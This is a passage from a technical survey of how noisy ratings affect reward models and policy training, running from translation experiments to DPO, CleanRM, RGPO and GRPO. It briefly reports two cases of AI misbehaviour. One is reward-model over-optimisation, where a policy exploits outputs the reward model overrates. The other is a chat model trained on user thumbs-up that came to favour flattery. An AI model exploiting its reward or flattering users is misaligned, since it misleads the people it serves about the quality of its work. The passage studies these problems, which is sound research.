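At the German system's average score of 38, the simulated rater's error on a single rating has a standard deviation of about 24 points. The system could still learn despite this noise because it trained on 167,000 ratings, which together produced a total gain of 2.82 points.

The ratings can be pooled because sentences share words and constructions. Suppose the system has two ways of translating a common German phrase, uses each half the time, and scores 5 points higher with the better one. If the phrase occurs in 2,000 sentences, each version collects 1,000 ratings. Rating noise then typically shifts the difference between the two averages by only about 1 point, so the better version is easy to identify. If the phrase occurs in 20 sentences, the noise typically shifts the difference by about 11 points, and the system could easily learn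 the wrong version. This suggests that noise mainly hinders learning about rarer words and constructions, which would be consistent with losing only part of the gain.

A similar calculation may explain why small amounts of noise do no harm. Even exact scores vary around the critic's predictions, because some sampled translations are better than others. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the size of this variation. Suppose its standard deviation is 20 points. Noise at 20 per cent of the human variance would raise it to only 23, while noise at the full human variance would raise it to 32, and at five times the human variance to 58. The damage would grow slowly at first and then faster, as it did in the experiments.

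### Later tests of the same kind

Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, reused the three distortions for an easier problem. They had eight finished German-to-English systems, and an algorithm learned from simulated ratings which one to use for each sentence. Noise had no clear effect. The three selection algorithms they tried reached BLEU scores of 35.0, 50.1 and 48.9 with exact scores, and 37.5, 50.7 and 48.9 with noisy ones. Skew did the most harm, lowering two of the three results, to 33.1 and 45.2. (Naradowsky and colleagues describe their skewed rater as harsh, but the setting they give, 0.25, makes a rater generous in the original formula.)

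Choosing among eight systems takes far less information than adjusting a network's parameters. The systems' BLEU scores on patents ranged from 8 to 62, and a hundred ratings with errors of 24 points are enough to estimate an average to within about 2.4 points. The contrast with the 2017 results suggests that noise does more harm when the algorithm has to learn finer distinctions.

No later experiment appears to have trained a large language model on scores with noise fitted to human raters. Researchers have usually chosen simpler kinds of noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) flips the rewards of small language models with fixed probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces a share of simulated ratings with random ones and finds that learning slows as that share grows. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds normally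 distributed errors to simulated ratings, with the same standard deviation for every score.

The closest parallel uses the real noise of an AI rater instead of simulated noise. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model score each answer 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 1,000 prompts, they measured how consistently the 16 rounds of scoring ranked eight answers, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The median across prompts was 0.61. For some answers, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5, which requires the rater to switch between 1 and 10.

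Patel and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these scores. With a standard algorithm and one score per answer, the trained model beat its untrained version in 53.2 per cent of comparisons. Using the most common of 16 scores raised this to 54.6 per cent, and 32 scores did slightly worse than 16. The test had 805 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. Repeated scoring did little to improve the model, though it could only remove the rater's inconsistency and not its lasting preferences.

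### Eight hundred translations rated by students

Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to know how to collect reliable ratings from people, and whether more reliable ratings lead to better translations. They translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one for general text and one adapted to the talks, and kept the 400 sentences whose two translations differed most in quality and least in length.

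Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations separately on a five-point scale. Another fourteen compared the translations in pairs and could state no preference. All were fluent in both languages and saw the German original without a reference translation. To check whether each student's judgments were consistent, Kreutzer and colleagues showed 200 of the translations and 100 of the pairs twice.

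Agreement was low in both tasks, even though the pairs had been chosen for their differences. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between raters and the average alpha between each rater's first and second answers.

| Ratings | Alpha between raters | Alpha within a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Scores standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardised scores, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
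| Pairs | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairs, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Standardising the scores removed differences in harshness and raised agreement between raters a little. Dropping raters who contradicted themselves raised it much more. Kreutzer and colleagues also tried keeping all the raters and dropping the translations they disagreed about most. With at least 70 per cent of the items left, alpha rose to 0.32 for scores and 0.35 for pairs.

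The students found it hard to weigh different kinds of errors against each other, and to score long sentences with a few serious mistakes. One of the translations whose scores varied most was fluent and correct but left out the second of two sentences. Raters had to decide how much to lower the score for such an omission, and their only guidance was that 1 meant very bad and 5 very good. In the pairwise task, they had difficulty with pairs that had similar faults. They rated comparing as slightly easier than scoring, and were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, though this second difference was too small to rule out chance.

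### From ratings to better translations

Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the students' judgements and trained reward models on them. They tested each reward model by correlating its scores for 1,314 new translations with the number of edits each translation needed to match a reference. Good translations need few edits, so a useful reward model should produce a negative correlation. They then used the reward models' scores as rewards to train a translation system that started at 27.0 BLEU. For comparison, they repeated everything with sentence-level BLEU in place of the students' judgements.

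| Judgements of the 800 translations | Correlation with edits needed | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' scores | −0.22 | 28.1 |
| Scores from the 8 most consistent students | −0.23 | 28.1 |
| Automatic scores | −0.26 | 28.2 |
| Students' comparisons | −0.13 | 27.8 |
| Comparisons from the 5 most consistent students | −0.13 | not reported |
| Comparisons based on automatic scores | −0.13 | 27.8 |

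Using either the students' scores or the automatic scores directly, without a reward model, gave 27.5 BLEU. Training on unlimited exact scores, one for every translation the system sampled, gave 32.5.

Learning from scores worked better than learning from comparisons, but human inconsistency does not seem to be the reason, because automatic judgements showed the same gap. Kreutzer and colleagues produced the automatic comparisons with a formula that turned a difference in score into a probability of preference. This made the comparisons vague, since a translation 20 points better than its rival would be preferred only 55 per cent of the time.

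Filtering the raters nearly doubled alpha but left the final BLEU unchanged. Kreutzer and colleagues say this is because the reward model improved only marginally.

The first is averaging. Alpha describes how well single ratings agree, but the reward model learned from averages over all the students. If n raters judge every item, a standard formula estimates the reliability of their average as

reliability of the average = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

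The average rating from all sixteen students, with an alpha of 0.28, has a calculated reliability of 0.86. For the eight most consistent students, with an alpha of 0.51, the figure is 0.89. Filtering barely improved the already fairly reliable average because it discarded half of the ratings. For comparisons, reliability would have fallen from 0.81 with fourteen students to 0.76 with five, and the reward model trained on filtered comparisons did very slightly worse. If each translation had received only one rating, the same filter would have cut the noise variance by more than half relative to the variance between translations, and might well have been worthwhile.

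The second problem, and the main one, was that the reward model had been trained on too few translations to score new ones accurately. Exact automatic scores for the same 800 translations led to 28.2 BLEU, only a tenth of a point more than the students' noisy ratings did. Exact scores for every sampled translation added another 4.3 points. The automatic scores had an advantage, though, because the final test also used BLEU.

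It is also hard to tell how much of the 1.1-point improvement came from the students' ratings. To keep the reward models from overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained them on 90,000 translations with automatic scores, which made up about 80 per cent of each training batch. They report no reward model trained on these extra translations alone or on shuffled student ratings, either of which would have shown what the students' ratings contributed.

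### Star ratings from shop customers

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes a failed attempt to improve translations of eBay product titles from English into Spanish. That failure prompted the study with students. Customers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and could give the translation one to five stars. They left about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, an average of about two each, but two-thirds of the titles had only one. Half of the titles averaged five stars.

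The system to be improved had never been trained on product titles and initially scored 28.4 BLEU on them. It then learned from the stored log, without producing new translations for customers to rate. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues also ran the same methods on about 62,000 titles with exact automatic scores, to check that the methods themselves worked.

| Training signal | BLEU with customers' stars | BLEU with exact automatic scores |
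|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Logged scores | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| Logged scores, shuffled among titles | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Logged scores and a reward model | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Shuffling assigns each translation the rating of some other translation, which destroys any information about quality. This eliminated the improvement from exact scores but made no difference with customers' stars, so the system had learned nothing useful from the stars. The two columns also differ in whose translations were rated, because customers rated eBay's production system and the automatic scores were for translations by the starting system. The effect of shuffling can still be seen within each column.

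The reward model predicted that the translations had improved by 1.5 points, but BLEU did not change and the number of edits needed went up. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues found that the model scored translations with major faults far too highly. Its predictions correlated with customers' ratings at only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for a reward model trained on automatic scores.

Choosing the best-rated translations did not help either. Training on five-star translations as if they were references raised the system's score to 34.4 BLEU, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and using every logged translation gave 34.5. The system benefited from seeing how product titles are translated, regardless of how customers had rated the translations.

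### Were the stars noisy or about something else?

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable ratings, which they checked in two ways. Three bilingual annotators, given detailed instructions, rated 1,000 of the titles again. They agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.12), although this coefficient counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). Three other annotators judged whether each of 2,000 customer ratings was reasonable. By majority vote, they accepted 42 per cent, mostly high ones.

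The annotators' low agreement shows that product titles are hard to rate. Many are strings of keywords, so it is unclear what a good translation would be. But noise alone probably cannot explain a correlation near zero. If the customers had been about as consistent as the students, and had judged the same thing as the annotators, the correlation should have been roughly 0.3, even allowing for the annotators' disagreements. This estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a measure of reliability, but with 1,000 titles, a true correlation of 0.3 would rarely be measured as −0.05 by chance.

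The more likely explanation is that many customers were rating something other than the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues say that the product, its photograph and satisfaction with the purchase may have influenced the ratings, and they cannot rule out malicious ratings. Customers gave one translated title for bean seeds an average of one star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Low ratings from customers who dislike the product are a systematic error, so collecting ratings from more customers would not have corrected it.

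The failure is therefore weak evidence about how much random noise training can withstand. In the simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, training with human-level noise still achieved about 70 per cent of the gain, because the simulated ratings were designed to be correct on average for each translation. The students had instructions and only the translation to judge, which probably made their average rating a better measure too.

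Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had more success with a signal that customers gave without rating anything. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the system received a reward for each word of its translation that matched the search. Trained this way, the system scored 34.5 BLEU, about the same as when trained on all the logged titles, but its translations contained more of the words that customers had searched for, with the share of matching words rising from 63 to 68 per cent. Although a click is no more deliberate than a star rating, this reward was based on the customer's own words, which the photograph could not change.

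*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with users' ratings of commercial chat models. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying good night. They also tended to skip clarifying questions and reward the final answer. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favoured flattery and long answers. The developers stopped using its predictions as direct rewards and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

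Written reactions may hold more information than star ratings or a thumbs up or down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on what users said when an answer disappointed them, and found that this helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such mixed results are partly due to how the models are evaluated. In their tests, models given the user's feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than models without it, but AI judges often preferred the answer that had not fixed it.

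## Reward models trained on noisy judgements

Developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements, then use its scores to train the policy. The judgements are mostly comparisons of two outputs, so rating noise takes the form of wrong labels. A reward model trained on enough labels can average out these errors, but one trained on too few learns some of them.

### How often noise reverses a comparison

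Take again two outputs with expected ratings of 60 and 40, whose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 26. If each output gets one rating and the higher rating wins, the label is wrong whenever the errors outweigh the 20-point gap. The chance of this is

chance of a wrong label = Φ(−(R₁ − R₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

R₁ and R₂ are the expected ratings of the two outputs, with R₁ the higher, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z. The difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of √(26² + 26²), or 36.8 points, so the chance that the second output gets the higher rating is Φ(−0.54), or 29 per cent. Averaging five ratings of each output divides both variances by five and lowers this chance to 11 per cent.

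| Gap between expected ratings | One rating each | Five ratings each | 25 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 45% | 38% | 25% |
| 20 points | 29% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 40 points | 14% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

The formula comes from Louis Thurstone's 1920s model of comparisons, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies to reward models. The formula assumes that rating errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If one person rates both outputs, the errors are not independent, because that person's harshness shifts both ratings equally and cancels out in the comparison. If harshness accounts for half of the variance, this lowers the chance of a wrong label from 29 to 22 per cent.

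Averaging raters' scores works better than counting their votes. Suppose five people rate two outputs, with independent errors, and each votes for the one they rated higher. The majority vote picks the wrong output 15 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the average score. Voting does worse because it treats a 2-point difference the same as a 50-point one.

### What random flips do to a Bradley–Terry model

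The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a logistic one. If two outputs have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If people prefer the first of two outputs in 90 per cent of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two outputs' rewards is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The other 10 per cent of choices are useful because without them the data would not limit the size of the gap.

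Now suppose that careless clicks reverse a further 20 per cent of the labels at random. The first output keeps 80 per cent of its original wins and gains 20 per cent of its original losses, so it wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent of the time. For a share f of reversed labels,

observed preference = (1 − 2f) p + f

The learned gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, slightly less than half its original size. The order stays the same as long as f is below 0.5, because a higher true preference still produces a higher observed one.

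| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True gap | Learned gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Large gaps shrink most because the observed preference can never exceed 80 per cent, so the reward model understates how bad the worst outputs are. Multiplying all its scores by a constant would restore their overall spread but not the relative sizes of the gaps. The table treats each pair separately and assumes unlimited labels. When a model scores many outputs, the gaps between them have to add up, so its distortions will be less regular.

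Raters who find it hard to tell outputs apart make a different pattern of errors from careless ones. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the model that multiplies the reward gap by β, a measure of each rater's reliability. With β = 0.5, a 90 per cent preference becomes 75 per cent, much as it does with random flips, but a 99 per cent preference becomes 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent under random flips. Such a rater still gets the obvious comparisons right, and all reward gaps shrink in proportion.

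### How limited data makes the noise permanent

Randomly flipping a fraction f of the preference labels moves the observed preference closer to 50 per cent, so detecting it takes more labels. For pairs that are close in quality, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)². Flipping 20 per cent of labels multiplies that number by 2.8, flipping 40 per cent by 25, and flipping 45 per cent by 100.

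Few developers can afford that many labels for each pair. A reward model compensates by learning from similar pairs, but where similar pairs are scarce, it will partly fit the errors in the labels, and those errors stay in the model after training ends. As with the reward models for translation, more consistent raters cannot make up for too few examples.

Training adds random errors to those already in the labels. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. These differences came from randomness in training, and they would not reveal label errors that misled all ten models in the same way.

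Optimising a policy against the reward model favours outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true ratings of a model's outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the reward model's errors. If a developer samples 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will be about 25 points above average but its true rating only 12.5 points above, because half of the apparent gain is error. Policy gradients have a similar effect, because they make overrated outputs more likely.

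In this calculation, the true rating still improves. It can fall if the reward model makes larger errors on unusual outputs, because optimisation moves the policy away from the outputs that people compared. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people perceive declines.

### Simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early simulator of human feedback, provided evidence that noisy labels contribute to over-optimisation. It prompted language models to choose the better of two answers, so that researchers could test training methods without paying crowd workers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 per cent), but its choices varied much less than people's.

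Dubois and colleagues added two kinds of variability to their simulated ratings. They used 13 simulated annotators with different language models, prompt formats and examples to imitate differences between people. They also reversed 25 per cent of the labels at random to imitate inconsistency within one person, which would turn a 90 per cent preference into 70 per cent. They then measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The noisy simulation had a higher rate (0.43) than people did (0.35), while the single GPT-4 prompt had a rate of 0.10.

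Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared reward models trained on each kind of label and optimised against them with three methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. With human labels and with noisy simulated ones, the trained model's win rate against a reference model rose and then fell, even as its reward-model score kept rising. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall. A researcher using only those labels would have wrongly concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer.

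Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels made the reward model less accurate. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because the labels from the single prompt and from the pool of 13 annotators may also have reflected different preferences. In a further test, over-optimisation was strongest with both kinds of variability, but it also seemed to occur with random flips alone, which makes noise a more likely cause.

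People also compared some of the trained models with the reference model. The starting model won 44 per cent of these comparisons. After PPO, the win rate was 50 per cent with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 43 per cent with noisy simulated labels. Realistic noise thus made the simulator better for comparing training methods but worse for producing a good model. Human labels gave the best result, 55 per cent, although they were much less consistent than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's greater consistency did not make up for the difference between its preferences and people's.

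### The cost of additional wrong labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates from earlier studies that 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels are wrong, meaning that they contradict a more trusted judgement such as an expert's. The rate was 19 to 37 per cent for crowd workers on one set of chatbot questions, and similar for reward models and AI judges. Some of these contradictions may be differences of view rather than mistakes.

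To measure the harm from wrong labels, Gao and colleagues trained a small language model with 770 million parameters to summarise online posts and answer users' requests. They used a larger model's scores as the true reward and introduced wrong labels in three ways: reversing labels at random, reversing them more often when the two scores were close, and adding normally distributed errors to the two scores before comparing them. The flip formula describes the third method.

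The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of prompts for which the trained model's answer had a higher true reward than the starting model's.

| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | each extra 10 percentage points costs less than 10 points |
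| Above 40% | an extra 10 percentage points can cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | still above 50%, so training helps |
| 50% | below 50%, so training does harm |

All three kinds of noise did about the same damage at the same noise rate. The damage grew faster as the rate rose, which fits the calculation of how many labels a developer needs. Going from 10 to 20 per cent wrong labels less than doubles that number, while going from 30 to 40 per cent quadruples it. Gao and colleagues expect their findings to apply to methods with a separate reward model, but they did not test this.

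A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model helped little and sometimes made results worse. A higher dropout rate, which switches off more of the network at random during training, clearly hurt results. Gao and colleagues had more success with filtering, keeping only pairs for which the true rewards implied at least an 80 per cent preference for one of the two. This discarded over half of the data but consistently improved results for the two kinds of noise that mainly affect close pairs. It did not help with purely random flips, because these are just as common among pairs with a clear winner.

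A developer is unlikely to do as well with filtering, because the filter used the same rewards that defined the correct labels. Developers have to use the noisy labels or another model to estimate which pairs are close in reward.

### Training only on pairs people agree about

One way to estimate this is to ask many people about each pair and discard the pairs they disagree on. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this with a simulated walking figure that had to learn to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of movements, and the majority choice became the label. A synthetic labeller always chose the movement with the higher score under the task's hand-written reward function.

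After one round of labelling, Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. The table shows performance as a fraction of that achieved with the hand-written reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
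| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on pairs with high agreement gave worse results than random selection on two tasks and about the same on the third. The majority vote of 50 people had probably already removed most of the random errors, leaving little for filtering to remove. Filtering may also have left mostly obvious comparisons, which give a model little information about finer differences. In the study by Gao and colleagues, each pair had a single label, so discarding the doubtful pairs removed many more errors. The tests were small, though. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the high- and low-agreement sets shared 27 of them.

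Metcalf and colleagues also compared human and synthetic labels over ten rounds, with 1,000 labelled pairs in total. The two did about equally well until the last round. In the training that followed, performance with human labels was 0.61 on standing, 0.80 on walking and 0.53 on running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 with synthetic labels.

Agreement among the raters had meanwhile risen from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, so disagreement does not explain why human labels fell behind. Some of the gap may come from systematic error, or from a difference between the movement people prefer and the movement the hand-written reward scores highly. With human labels, for example, the figure that was supposed to walk learned to run, and more raters would not have corrected that.

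### Correcting the labels with a few clean ones

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct for it on average without identifying the wrong ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for yes-or-no labels on single answers. Let μ be the chance that a good answer is marked bad, and ν the chance that a bad answer is marked good. If p is the chance that an answer is truly good,

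chance of a "good" label = (1 − μ − ν) p + ν

This is the flip equation for comparisons, with two separate error rates, and 1 − μ − ν is Youden's index, J. CleanRM estimates both error rates for each answer, because raters make fewer mistakes on an answer that ignores a clear instruction than on one that offers sympathy instead of practical help.

These rates cannot be estimated from noisy labels alone, so the method also needs a small set of trusted labels, for example from experts. A small network estimates μ and ν for every noisy example, and solving the equation with these values turns each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. The method then compares the corrected examples with the trusted ones, using both the answers' text and their labels. It adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch between the two sets, as measured by optimal transport. The corrected examples should eventually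 resemble trusted ones with similar text.

The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Normally, the loss for a "good" label is L₁, the penalty for failing to predict "good". CleanRM replaces it with

corrected loss = ((1 − ν) L₁ − μ L₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

where L₀ is the penalty for failing to predict "bad". If both error rates are 0.2, a "good" label counts as 1.33 "good" labels minus 0.33 of a "bad" one. A matching formula applies to "bad" labels, and over many labels the errors cancel exactly. The drawback is that individual labels pull harder on the model as J approaches zero, so the correction needs more data when labels are very noisy.

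Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average label.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
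| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain came from estimating a separate error rate for each answer, which suited the noise in the test. CleanRM also improved the policy trained on its rewards. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 on a safety benchmark after training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM.

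The method assumes that every answer has one true label and that μ + ν is below 1, so labels are right more often than chance. The tests used the datasets' original labels as the "clean" ones, and these may contain errors. If the experts who supply the clean labels share a bias, the method will learn that bias as if it were correct. CleanRM also does not yet handle comparisons.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

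Some datasets record which annotator gave each label, so researchers can estimate each annotator's reliability without clean labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO. RGPO starts with an estimate of the true preference for each pair and measures how often each annotator matches it. It then re-estimates the preferences, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Statisticians have used this procedure for unreliable observers since the 1970s.

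Suppose two annotators who are right 90 per cent of the time prefer answer A, and three who are right 60 per cent of the time prefer B. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9² to 1.5³, or 24 to 1. The method therefore assigns a probability of 0.96 to A being better, even though most annotators chose B.

RGPO also gives contested pairs less weight in training. In this example the reliability-weighted votes are tied (2 × 0.9 against 3 × 0.6), so the pair receives the minimum weight of 0.5. A unanimous pair receives 0.88 when the formula's scaling setting is 1. The weighting is therefore mild, since a perfectly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

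Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, none of which uses a separate reward model. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a DPO-trained Llama model from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent on one benchmark, and its win rate on another from 43.7 to 46.6. Most results improved, but a few became slightly worse. In one case on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, preference training without RGPO had lowered the model's score from 31.6 to 12.3 per cent, and adding RGPO raised it only to 25.6.

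The length-corrected win rate on MultiPref was 35.8 per cent without the reliability estimates and 37.5 per cent without the training weights, so the estimates contributed most of the improvement. They worked partly by discarding doubtful pairs. RGPO classed 29 per cent of the pairs as ties and left them out, compared with 12 per cent when all annotators counted equally. But removing the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about raised the win rate only to 36.1 per cent, so this kind of filtering does not explain the whole gain.

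The method assumes that each pair has one true preference and that annotators make independent errors, at rates that do not depend on how hard the pair is. Someone with an unusual but consistent taste therefore looks unreliable, and the method reduces the influence of the kind of minority view found in the psychiatrists' ratings. Sparse data can also make annotators look unreliable, and Huang and colleagues found that those with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 had no annotator identities, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list instead, and those reliability estimates may not describe individual people.

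### Predicting disagreement as well as quality

Bradley–Terry reward models cannot distinguish a small difference in quality from strong disagreement. Suppose two outputs have expected ratings of 60 and 40. If ratings have a standard deviation of 26, the better output wins 71 per cent of comparisons, and the learned reward gap is 0.9. If the standard deviation is 10, it wins 92 per cent and the gap is 2.5, although the expected ratings are the same.

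Fang and colleagues instead train a model to predict an average rating and a standard deviation for each answer. The model uses the flip formula to turn these into the probability of a preference, and learns from the share of annotators who chose each answer. But comparisons alone cannot determine both, because ratings of 60 and 40 with a standard deviation of 26 give the same preference probability as ratings of 6 and 4 with a standard deviation of 2.6.

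To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels, called anchors, for whether each answer is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 30 and 70, and an answer has an 88 per cent chance of passing the first and a 35 per cent chance of passing the second. On a bell curve, the low threshold is then about 1.17 standard deviations below the average and the high threshold about 0.39 above it. The 40 points between them span 1.56 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 26 and the average about 60.

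The anchors improved accuracy in most tests. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref identified the better answer in 71.7 per cent of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Predicting a variance without anchors raised this only to 73.2 per cent, while adding anchors from a DeepSeek language model raised it to 80.4 per cent. On a second benchmark, the anchored model scored 58.2 per cent, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3 per cent.

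Some of the gain probably came from the judge rather than from modelling the variance, because the competing models learned without the anchor labels, which were verdicts from a strong language model or an existing reward model. Under the theory, an anchor records whether one randomly drawn human rating passes a threshold, but the actual anchors came from a single outside score for each answer. The predicted variance may therefore partly reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

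The predicted variance still helped when Fang and colleagues used a reward model to select the best of several answers. They got better results by ranking the answers on a low quantile of the predicted ratings, which penalises high variance. The anchored models also remained stable during PPO training, while the unanchored variance model deteriorated quickly as the policy exploited it. The method assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak, so it cannot distinguish two opposed camps of raters from a broad spread of opinion.

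### Limiting changes where the reward model is uncertain

Another approach leaves the reward model's errors in place and makes the policy more cautious about them. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of the reward estimate, so the objective for an answer y to a prompt x becomes

estimated reward − variance × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

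where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model. Suppose two answers start out equally likely. One has an estimated reward of 2 with a variance of 4, and the other has a reward of 1.5 with a variance of 1. If both variances were 1, the best policy would choose the first answer 62 per cent of the time. With the actual variances, it chooses that answer only 29 per cent of the time, because its higher score is less trustworthy.

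In the main test, Banerjee and colleagues used the average score of ten reward models as the reward and the variance between their scores as the uncertainty. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with the usual penalty and 80 with the new one, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. With the usual penalty, 29 per cent of the copies were worse than the starting model after training, compared with 5 per cent with the new one. The new penalty made training more dependable, but the average true reward was statistically the same.

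Six further tests used language models as judges, which gave a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. The risk of ending up worse than the starting model fell in all six, from 36 to 7 per cent in the best case and from 48 to 41 per cent in the weakest. These tests favoured the method because the reward was drawn at random from the judge's range and the true reward was the midpoint of that range, so the errors averaged zero and the variance was known exactly.

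The supporting proof likewise assumes that errors are normally distributed, average zero and are independent from one answer to the next. A real reward model's errors are not independent, because the model scores similar answers with the same parameters and can overrate many of them at once. A group of reward models can also agree on a wrong score. If raters preferred fluent mistranslations, all ten models would learn that preference from the shared labels, their scores would agree, and the penalty would do little to stop the policy from exploiting it.

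## Rescaling rewards within a group of answers

Many training algorithms rescale rewards, whether from people or a reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most widely used, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division gives every prompt's rewards the same spread, even when the differences between them are nearly all noise.

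### The calculation

Each answer's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm multiplies each answer's score vector by the answer's advantage, which is its rating minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group mean serves as the baseline, so the algorithm doesn't need a trained critic. If four translations of one sentence receive ratings of 30, 45, 55 and 70, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 14.6 and the advantages are −1.37, −0.34, +0.34 and +1.37.

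The group mean includes the answer's own rating, which a strict baseline would exclude. With four answers, each answer's deviation from the group mean is therefore three quarters of its difference from the mean of the other three. This shrinks every update by the same factor but does not change the direction of learning.

Dividing has a larger effect. The squared advantages always add up to the number of answers, unless all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses this to explain the damage from noise. If a reward is a true value plus noise with variance τ², then

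group variance ≈ variance of the true values + τ²

Dividing by the square root of this sum gives the rewards for every prompt a variance of 1, whether they differ because of quality or noise. When most of a prompt's variance is noise, the division enlarges accidental differences until they count as much as real differences on other prompts.

### Two groups with equally noisy ratings

Suppose two prompts have four answers each, and ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points around the true values. In the close group, the true values are 49, 50, 50 and 51. In the wide group, they are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The table applies the same four errors to both groups.

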